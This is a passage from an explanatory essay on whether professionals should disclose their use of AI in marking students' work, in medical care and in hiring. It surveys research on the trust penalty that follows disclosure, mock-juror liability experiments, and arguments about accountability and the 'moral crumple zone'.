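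When the work deserved 8, teachers' corrected marks fell short of a fair mark in both groups, but the gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the work deserved only 2, the label made no significant difference. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right and wrong, which Hannah's tutor would not have. If the British and Greek results are both right, software tends to mark the strongest essays too low, and teachers are less likely to correct that kind of error when it comes from AI.

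Hannah would reasonably act differently if she knew. She could ask for someone to read the essay without seeing the 62, or whether her tutor had formed a view before seeing that mark. If she doesn't know, she sees only a 64 and a rule against disputing academic judgement. So a university that works this way should tell students that software proposes marks and explain how the teacher checks them.

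A department could also have staff and software mark in parallel. Ofqual's working paper, quoted by Wonkhe, says this "avoids anchoring", the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. It also acknowledges that a full human review of every answer does not improve efficiency. A department that wants to save time therefore relies on the software's judgment for at least some of the mark, and its students have a strong claim to know that.

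### When AI marks alone

Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in England in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, partly because those rules require a human judgment. It also feared unfairness from bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the software awards marks. Its 2026 update leaves the regulatory approach the same, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. The EU's AI Act covers education as well as hiring.

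The Massachusetts education department (DESE) says on its website that a combination of people and computers scores the essays in its state tests, known as MCAS. The software learns from thousands of answers that trained people have scored.

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that three students' scores did not fit their essays. Two were off by one or two points, and a district official re-rated the third from zero to six out of seven. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state's contractor rescored them. People were already scoring 10% of the essays as a check on the AI scoring, but the state learned of the fault only when districts reviewed their preliminary results.

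The teacher could catch the scoring error because she had the essay as well as the score, and because the state had set aside time for schools to report problems. Telling the public about automated scoring was not enough on its own. A parent who knew about the software but saw only a zero would have suspected an error but had no evidence of one.

Texas introduced automated scoring with much less publicity in 2023, and computers now score about three-quarters of written answers on its state tests. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores the Dallas school district asked to have rechecked went up. Dallas presumably chose scores it doubted, so this doesn't measure the general error rate. But it shows that people act on information about scoring when they have it. One student whose score changed could then fit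 another advanced class into her schedule.

Individual students also act on what they know about AI marking. In an essay for CT Mirror, a student describes losing marks on a psychology assignment for citing several studies, because an AI tool had read "at least one" piece of evidence as "only one". The student wrote a three-paragraph appeal, and the teacher awarded the point. In AlGhamdi's course, where students could choose, 60 agreed to AI marking, 13 declined and three never returned the form.

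Evidence from one campus suggests that teachers can tell students about AI marking and offer a real appeal without having to handle many regrade requests. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025), instructors told 271 students at the start of the semester that GPT-4 would grade most of their short answers, and that anyone could ask for a person to regrade one. Students asked for this in 1.41% of cases, and slightly more often for answers that a human had marked. A regrade could lower the mark, which probably discouraged some requests, and the researchers note that students at that university rarely contest grades.

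### Teaching assistants and scanners

Instructors have long left some marking to other people and machines. A student in a class of 300 may never learn which teaching assistant marked her exam, and scanners have marked multiple-choice tests for decades. If universities didn't have to tell her about either, it is hard to see why they should have to tell her about AI marking.

The comparison with a scanner is easier to answer, because a scanner applies a key that a teacher wrote, and a student who has the key can check every mark. Students who write essays don't expect a scanner to mark them. Ofqual similarly doesn't count computer marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the system can't depart from them. Massachusetts also used to mark the two kinds of question differently. Massachusetts DESE (2019) explained that machines had always scored the multiple-choice questions, while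 trained people read the open-ended answers.

Teaching assistants are a better comparison. They can be tired or inexperienced, and correlations between human markers show that a different marker might have put a student in a different grade band. No university warns students about this. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes a similar point on behalf of the industry, saying that exam systems use double marking and moderation because no single person is perfectly consistent. The rules on delegation let a professional use a supervised assistant without naming them.

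But students generally know that assistants mark, and an assistant can explain a mark and admit to having misread a page. The comparison therefore supports a general notice rather than silence. Hannah needs to know that software proposes marks on this course, but she doesn't need to know which model proposed her 62, just as she doesn't need to know an assistant's name.

### Whether teachers should follow the rules they set for students

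In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT in her business professor's lecture notes. His slides had misspellings and photos of people with extra body parts. She filed a formal complaint. According to The Boston Globe, she objected that the professor was using AI after telling his students not to. She asked for a refund of the course's tuition, more than $8,000, and the university refused.

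The student complained about undisclosed AI in teaching materials and raised other objections to the professor's teaching. She did not allege that AI had graded her, though people often cite this case in arguments about AI marking. The professor, Rick Arrowood, said he hadn't used the materials in class. He regretted not checking them more closely and now thinks professors should tell students when and how they use AI.

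The hypocrisy charge is weak for lecture notes. Students have to disclose AI use because their work is evidence of what they can do, and undisclosed help makes that evidence misleading. Lecture notes aren't evidence of the professor's ability. One English professor compared them to the lesson plans and case studies that teachers have long taken from publishers. Stapleton could, however, fairly demand notes that someone had checked.

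The charge of a double standard is much stronger for grades. A teacher presents a mark as his own judgment, just as a student presents an essay as her own work. If she must say that a chatbot drafted her argument, he has the same reason to say that a chatbot proposed her mark. That reason applies only to help that affects what the reader relies on, so he need not mention using a spell-checker unless she must.

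Current rules on AI use are much stricter for students than for the staff who mark their work. A student in England who uses AI in coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire A-level or GCSE, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). Daka's *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (2026) found that Imperial College London strictly regulates students' use of AI but appears to have no firm guidance on how much lecturers may use it in assessment. Practice varies by department, and some staff use AI to help with marking. Northeastern's policy comes closer to equal treatment, since it requires attribution of AI use and a review of the output for accuracy. A lecturer who asks students to state which AI tools they used, and for what, could return the marked essay with the same statement about the marking.

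## What disclosure does to trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%.

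The *disclosure penalty* is the fall in trust, or in perceived competence, when a professional admits to using AI. It gives professionals a reason to keep quiet, so its size and cause matter, as does whether it would also affect a patient who has known her doctor for years.

### Why people trust the discloser less

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, found that disclosing AI use lowered trust among participants who included legal analysts and hiring managers. The loss was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output.

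Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. People expect human effort in writing, thinking and judging, so work done with AI looks less proper, and they hesitate to rely on the person who did it. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three parts: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person seems committed to the work, and whether the work is authentically theirs. They argue that people first notice that using AI is unusual, which leads them to question the person's commitment and authenticity, and then to trust the person less. A vignette experiment supported that sequence.

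In the follow-up, the researchers also asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen applicants and draw up shortlists. Of these, 76 had concerns. Some thought she was "taking the easy route", and one described her as "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". The researchers defined each kind of legitimacy for the participants before asking about it, so it is not surprising that the answers fit their three categories. But when asked whether her *disclosure* was appropriate, people mostly answered by criticising her use of ChatGPT, which they knew about only because she had told them.

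Trust fell furthest in the Arizona experiments when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. When the message said at the outset that AI had generated it, readers found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers found out afterwards, they thought the source much less trustworthy and less open. Labelling a hospital's AI-generated leaflets may therefore reduce what patients learn from them, but the hospital risks its reputation if patients discover the AI use later.

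### Doctors who say they use AI

Medicine has some of the most detailed experiments on professionals. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw invented adverts for family doctors. One group's advert did not mention AI, while the other three groups saw similar adverts that said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

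| What the advert said about AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Used for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Used for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating, but not by much. The largest drop was 0.41 standard deviations, in willingness to book with a doctor who used AI for treatment. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a person who saw the plain advert would be more willing to book than a person who saw the treatment advert about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

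The penalty for administrative AI is harder to explain as a reaction to software influencing medical decisions. The differences between the three AI adverts were not statistically significant, so a doctor who used AI for paperwork did about as badly as one who used it to choose treatments. People seem to treat the word "AI" in an advert as a general clue about what the doctor is like.

An overlapping team ran the study behind the October 2026 news reports of an "AI-use penalty" for doctors. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 American adults three adverts each, which said either that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy or that it never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were less willing to book, recommend the doctor or follow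 the treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The AI statement accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to book and in willingness to follow the plan, after allowing for the other factors the researchers varied, and for 1% of the variation in what people would pay.

The doctor's age, gender and race made no reliable difference to the penalty for using AI. Unexpectedly, participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older participants did on almost every measure. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

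The 2026 experiment probably overstates how much disclosure reduces trust, because it compares a doctor who uses AI with one who promises never to. The researchers chose that comparison so that nobody would have to guess what an advert implied if it didn't mention AI. But a doctor deciding whether to disclose can either mention AI or say nothing, which is the comparison in the 2025 study. The 2026 result is more relevant to the commercial temptation to advertise a practice as free of AI.

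Colleagues also judge professionals more harshly for using AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated doctors who used no AI, relied on it as their main tool, or used it to verify their own decisions. They rated doctors who relied on AI as less skilled and those who only verified with it somewhat better, but they preferred doctors who used none. Clinicians know more about these tools than most patients do, so unfamiliarity with AI can't fully explain the lower ratings.

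### AI drafts and honest labels

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of disclosure when the AI's work is good. In it, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system rated replies to invented patient questions about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 the others. Regardless of who had written a reply, the researchers told participants that it came from a human, that it came from AI, or nothing about its source, and some of these labels were deliberately false.

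Participants preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On a five-point scale, the AI's text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. Being told that AI wrote a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with being told that a human wrote it, and by 0.09 compared with being told nothing. The seriousness of the question made no significant difference.

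These numbers weaken the case for hiding the use of AI. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the label depended on who had really written the text, so the two effects can be added. On that basis, a patient who received an AI draft labelled as AI would still be about 0.17 points more satisfied than one who received a doctor's own reply labelled as the doctor's. Disclosure would lower satisfaction slightly, but the clinic would keep more than half of the gain from using the software. Overall, 78% of participants were satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, against 82% when told that a human had.

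The wording patients liked best is more troubling. When the researchers asked participants to rank five disclosures, a third ranked first a sentence saying that Dr T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Cavalier and colleagues recommend simple wording and are adopting this sentence at Duke. It is short, but it credits Dr T. with writing the message even if software drafted it and the doctor approved it. "Automated tools" could also mean a spell-checker. A clinic that chooses its notice by patient preference will tend to choose a less informative one.

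### What the AI did and when the doctor looked

*How to Disclose?* notes that research on disclosure has mostly compared a label with no label. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, went further by describing what the software did. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In one version, the doctor used no AI. In another, the AI highlighted features in retinal images, and the doctor made the diagnosis. In the third, the AI also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

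Average trust in the doctor's decision, on a seven-point scale, was 5.28 without AI and 5.37 with highlighting, a negligible difference. It fell to 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. People accepted AI that assisted the doctor's judgment but were warier of AI that shaped it, a distinction that participants in the advert study did not make. This is probably because patients can see in a consultation how the doctor used the software, but learn from an advert only that the doctor has it.

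In the second experiment, with 570 people, the researchers also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. If the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. If the doctor made an independent assessment first, most of that gap disappeared and the rest was not significant. Several participants in the first experiment had asked for this order unprompted, including one who wanted doctors not to be "primed by the AI's suggestion".

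That finding is hard to reconcile with the Arizona result that trust still fell when people heard that a human had reviewed the AI's output. This may be because reviewing an answer is different from reaching one. Anyone can claim to have reviewed the software's work, and the public seems to suspect, as the experiments on clinicians and Greek teachers suggest, that a person who sees the answer first will tend to accept it. If a doctor forms a view before seeing the software's, the patient can recognise that view as the doctor's own work.

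The German participants were 25 on average, and most were part-time students, so older patients may react differently. The researchers also excluded many people who could not correctly recall what the doctor had done with the AI, although including them gave a similar pattern for trust. Real patients may be no better at remembering such details from a notice.

### Imagined doctors and real ones

The participants in these medical experiments judged invented doctors or invented messages. They were not dealing with a real symptom, a bill or a doctor they had known for years, and a rating of 3.2 instead of 3.6 does not show that anyone would have cancelled an appointment. Reis and Choi's team note that patients usually know much more about a doctor than one advert tells them, which could make the AI statement matter less. The team had also made the statement very noticeable.

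Ratings of trust do not always predict what people say they would do. In the first German experiment, willingness to follow the doctor's advice fell only slightly, from 5.55 without AI to 5.42 when AI suggested a diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. In the second, people were significantly less willing to follow advice when AI had suggested the diagnosis than when it had only highlighted images. The results conflict on whether distrust leads people to refuse advice, which is the practical question for medicine.

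In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said that their opinion of their own provider would not change if the provider used AI. Some thought it would improve, because using AI would show that the doctor was keeping up with new technology. Those who had known their doctors for years judged them more by that experience than by their tools. These answers were also predictions, but about real relationships. They suggest that disclosure reduces trust most at a first meeting, or with a radiologist the patient never meets.

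Two classroom studies offer some evidence of what people do when the AI is real. Students in the American political science classes and the Saudi computer graphics course knew about the AI marking, and most went along with it. Neither study measured trust, though, and the students may have had reasons other than trust for not objecting.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers saw news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed notice explaining how AI had contributed. The researchers measured trust through subscriptions as well as questionnaires, and only the detailed notice reduced it on either measure. Yet many readers said they preferred the details or wanted the option to open them. A portal message could similarly give every patient a one-sentence notice, with a link for those who want to know how the hospital tested the software.

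### Whether the penalty shrinks as AI becomes ordinary

If people distrust AI use partly because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as more professionals use AI. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this will happen. The penalty has lasted several years so far. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes experiments from 2022 in which people believed news less when they knew AI had written it. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, in which disclosing AI significantly lowered readers' evaluations in 14. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages AI had only helped to write and for those it had written entirely. The creative-writing results may not extend to diagnoses, because readers may want a human author for reasons that don't apply to a medical scan.

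No study described here has repeated the same test on similar people over several years, which is the only good way to see a trend. The two American advert studies are ten months apart but used different scales and comparison adverts. The larger penalty among younger adults and the drop in openness to medical AI between 2024 and 2026 in the Ohio State poll both count against the idea that familiarity will remove the penalty.

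A stronger reason for doubt is that AI has become ordinary for doctors much faster than for patients. Doctors used AI in an average of 1.1 ways in 2023 and 2.3 in 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Yet Ashoo reports that 37% of American adults believe no provider has ever used AI in their care. Patients can't get used to a practice they don't know about, so if doctors keep quiet until patients are used to AI, that may never happen.

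*LLM or Human?* (2026) found the opposite effect among machine-learning experts who read research summaries. Those who knew that a language model had been involved trusted the summaries more and rated their quality higher. Many of the experts believed that authors ought to disclose AI, so they may have taken the notice as a sign of integrity. When they did not know who had written a summary, some were distracted by looking for robotic phrases and words such as "delve". These experts are far more familiar with AI than most patients. Still, their reaction suggests that trust depends on how normal disclosure is, as well as how normal AI is, because someone who discloses where everyone is expected to is just following the rules.

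When disclosure is voluntary, a doctor who discloses AI use loses some trust, while a doctor who uses the same software in silence does not, even if their work is equally good. Schilke and Reimann warn that this penalty can encourage people to conceal AI use. A rule requiring both doctors to disclose removes the advantage of silence, if enforced. Doctors who use no AI would keep their advantage, but patients who prefer such doctors are entitled to choose them.

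### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Some professionals may conclude that they should not mention AI because disclosure lowers trust and so harms patients, who are more likely to follow advice from doctors they trust. Reis et al. (2025) add that trust in a practitioner is closely linked to how well patients feel after treatment.

The argument treats trust as good whether or not the doctor deserves it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, separates trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. A doctor's trustworthiness is whether she is careful and competent. Trust is what the patient believes about her, and trusting behaviour is what the patient does, such as taking the pills. Silence about AI can preserve the patient's trust without making the doctor any more careful.

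Suppose either of two radiologists could read Rosa's chest scan. One examines the images and records a view before opening the software's rating. The other sees the software's "low risk" rating first, glances at the images and signs the report. Rosa will trust them equally if neither mentions the software, and so will trust the second too much. If both say only "we use AI", she may distrust them equally and trust the first too little. She can tell them apart only if she learns how each used the software. People in the German experiments made that distinction when they had the information, which is evidence that patients can use disclosure and don't only react against it.

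The second radiologist could describe his glance as a careful review. A notice helps patients trust the right doctor only if it is true, so a hospital that promises an independent reading should have logs showing that it took place.

This also explains why the penalty is weak evidence against disclosure. The HR manager's acquaintances were reacting to something they cared about, and concealing it would have left them with a higher but mistaken opinion of her. If such a penalty justified concealment, a surgeon could hide a high rate of complications because patients find it off-putting. The case for disclosure also doesn't depend on the finding that people react worst when someone else exposes the AI. That finding is a reason for honesty only when exposure is likely. Readers of the public health messages did not suspect AI when nobody told them, so a doctor who cared only about being trusted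 might reasonably risk saying nothing.

The best argument against disclosure is that it can make patients trust good advice too little. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read medical advice that was identical except for its supposed source. Those who believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, found the advice less reliable and less empathetic and said they would be less willing to follow it, although the label was no evidence of whether the advice was right. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a survey about AI in place of a doctor, in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human provider. Most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

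Rosa could be harmed in this way if she reads that software rated her nodule, decides the whole report is unreliable, and skips the scan due in a year, which would catch a cancer the software had missed. If she asks for a second reading instead, it will take some of a radiologist's time. Distrust is a much smaller problem when a patient can check the result, which is a reason to offer a second reading in the same message as the notice.

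The objection is serious, but it doesn't justify silence. Doctors warn men that prostate surgery can cause incontinence, and nobody concludes that they should stop, although some men will then refuse an operation that would have helped them. The medical experiments also counted any loss of trust as a harm, and none of them tested whether the label helped people notice bad AI advice. The California legislators who worried about an assistant recommending thirty Tylenol tablets wanted patients to trust that kind of advice less. Patients need calibrated trust, which *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) defines as trust that matches what AI can reliably do. A fall in average trust can't show whether patients' trust has become better or worse calibrated.

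The risk of misplaced distrust affects what the notice should say. "AI was involved in your care" gives patients a reason for doubt but no way to resolve it. If a doctor thinks a patient is about to refuse good advice because of the software, she can say what she did herself: "I read your scan before I looked at the program's result, and we agreed. It has done well on patients like you, but it can miss small changes, so please don't skip the scan next year." If this isn't true, she can't say it, and the patient's doubts may be justified.

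## What disclosure does to responsibility

If the scan later turns out to show cancer, the patient can hold the doctor to a statement like that one. Supporters of disclosure see stronger accountability as one of its main benefits, because people can't question an AI system's part in a decision, or sue over it, unless they know it had one. Critics argue that disclosure weakens accountability, because a doctor, lawyer or employer whose work causes harm can answer that they disclosed their use of AI.

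### What people can do with a bare notice

Supporters of disclosure overstate how much lawsuits depend on it. Suppose Rosa's nodule turns out to be cancer, and a careful radiologist would have called her back within three months. She can sue over the careless reading without knowing about the software, and her lawyer may find its rating in the hospital's records. But most people with doubts about their care never consult a lawyer, and they can't ask about software they don't know exists.

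Now suppose the hospital had told her, "We used AI in your care." She could ask about it, and a lawyer would know to request the software's output. To work out whether she has a complaint, and against whom, she would need to know more:

- **Which tool it was.** She could then find out who made it and whether anyone had tested it on people like her.
- **What it reported.** A "low risk" rating and a "high risk" rating point to different mistakes.
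- **What the radiologist did with the report.** This includes whether the radiologist disagreed with the software, and whether they examined the images before seeing its rating.

If the software rated the nodule high risk and the radiologist overruled it, the patient's complaint is about the radiologist. If the software rated it low risk and the radiologist agreed after a proper look, the fault may lie with the software, with the hospital that bought it, or with nobody, since some early cancers look harmless. The hospital's disclosure would be true in all of these cases.

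A bare notice is much more useful to the client with the settlement offer than to Owen, the applicant with the misread date. A lawyer has to answer truthfully when a client asks about AI, so the client can ask what the software predicted and whether the lawyer agreed, preferably before signing. In most places the recruiter doesn't have to answer Owen's questions, so a notice like "We may use AI to assess your application" isn't enough. He needs to see the dates the software recorded.

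A notice helps people hold someone responsible only if somebody has a record and a duty to produce it. The hospital doesn't need to put the whole record in Rosa's portal message, but it should be able to give it to her when she asks.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's output

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have used invented cases to test how jurors might react. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two cases in which a patient was suing a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants heard how often the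 AI was wrong.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the equivalent figure for the lung case as 78.7%. Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologists. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

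These results support disclosing the software's output to patients, as well as the fact that the hospital used AI. That output could be among the best evidence for either the patient or the radiologist, and a patient who hears only that the hospital used AI can't tell which. In Rosa's case the software agreed with the radiologist, so revealing its rating might well help the defence.

Two other experiments concern treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. In the scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or a dose five times higher for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so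 a low rating means a higher risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023.

| AI's advice | What the doctor did | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 |
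| Unusual dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Doctors who kept to the standard dose against the software's advice were rated no higher than doctors who followed its advice to give an unusual one. Doctors who overruled standard advice were rated lowest in both years, although the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Tacconelli and colleagues also collected ratings from 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors also rated overruling standard advice lowest, at 5.31, and rated following the AI's advice at about 6, whether it was standard or unusual.

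None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had told the patient about the AI, so they can't show whether a jury would be kinder to a doctor who had disclosed its use or harsher to one who had not.

Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans because they are afraid to disagree with the software. If doctors also had to tell patients about every disagreement, they would have one more reason to go along with the software. It seems better for the hospital to record disagreements routinely and release the record on request.

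Such a record, which Rosa would want to see, can also protect a careful doctor. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team, 282 mock jurors considered the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so either could explain the difference. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI has missed the problem too.

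### Whether advisers who disclose give worse advice

The critics' claim draws on research into a different kind of disclosure. Doctors increasingly have to reveal conflicts of interest, such as payments from a drug company, so that patients can allow for possible bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this kind of disclosure can backfire. In the experiment, as described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. An experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh had much the same result.

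One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have given a warning feel freer to act badly. In a further experiment, participants thought misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. Some advisers also exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, though a smaller group became more restrained.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some had advisers who recommended the worse roll and gained if they picked it. Without disclosure, 52% of them took this advice. When the adviser admitted the conflict, 81% did, even though they trusted the advice less. After the disclosure, they felt pressure to help the adviser, and refusing felt like an accusation. The effect was weaker when people learned of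 the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think.

Rosa could feel a similar pressure if the radiologist told her about the software in person, since asking for a second reading might sound like an insult. Asking would probably be easier if she read about the software at home, in a message that already offered the second reading.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduced bias in advice when advisers had reputations to protect, when clients could punish them, or when a norm of putting patients first applied. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and reply that the advisers in them were plainly lying, whereas most biased doctors sincerely believe their advice. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the distinction is fair.

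Moral licensing is a plausible worry with AI, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether professionals do worse work after disclosing that they used it. The older findings apply only in part. An adviser with a conflict of interest gains from the bad advice itself, while a doctor who uses AI mostly saves time, so the equivalent danger is careless checking. A radiologist might look less closely at a scan because the patient already knows that software was involved. Cain and Banker expect disclosure to do least about lapses like this, which are easy to deny, even to oneself. An experiment could test for the effect by giving radiologists scans with planted software errors and telling half of them that the patients had received a notice.

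### Disclosure as absolution

Even if professionals work just as carefully after giving notice, hospitals may treat the notice as an excuse. Spector-Bagdady and London, writing in Bioethics Today, start from the idea that consent is special because it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A surgeon is allowed to cut a patient open because the patient agreed. But a patient who signs a form about AI has not necessarily accepted whatever the software does.

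They reply that consent works this way only for choices that depend on a patient's own values. A hospital doesn't ask patients to agree to its standards for sterilising an operating theatre, because those standards protect everyone and no patient is in a position to judge them. They put the evidence behind a sepsis alert in the same category.

Hatherley worries that hospitals will use a signed form to avoid responsibility, partly because patients cannot prevent the harm themselves. Hospitals and developers can test a system alongside normal care before relying on its output, audit it for bias and monitor it after an update. Disclosure also does not help when nobody can explain a system, because a doctor who relied on it could still give no reason beyond the AI's output.

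This is a good argument against treating notice as a defence, and the law normally doesn't treat it as one. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Telling the patient about AI changes none of this. The doctor still owes the duty, and the test for a breach is still what a competent doctor would have done.

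A warning covers the risks that remain when the doctor does the work properly. The man with prostate cancer can't complain of the incontinence he was warned about if the surgeon operated well, but he can if the surgeon was careless. Likewise, "the software can miss small cancers" is a fair warning about a cancer that a careful radiologist would also have missed, but it doesn't excuse a radiologist who barely looked.

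A person has to agree to a waiver to give up the right to sue, and the law limits waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital required for admission. The ABA's model rules bar lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent advice. But a notice can work as a waiver in practice if people who remember signing something assume they have no case.

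Disclosure can shift some responsibility to the person who receives it if it gives them a warning they can act on. A patient who knows that a computer checked only for diabetic eye disease bears some responsibility if he then ignores his blurred vision. Mr Park could not have acted on a notice about the sepsis alert, so giving him one would not have reduced the hospital's responsibility for his death.

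### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Research on blame largely fits Elish's description. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who concluded that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator is in control. Doctors were consistently judged more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

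*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as rejecting qualified loan applicants from a protected group, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing AI as having too little autonomy to be responsible.

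People sometimes blame AI for part of what they would otherwise blame on its user. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Hohenstein and Jung that found this effect when people used AI to communicate. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, labelling a message as written with AI's help made an accusation seem less cold and an apology less warm. If a hospital sends a patient an apology for a missed cancer and discloses that AI drafted it, the patient may give the apology little weight.

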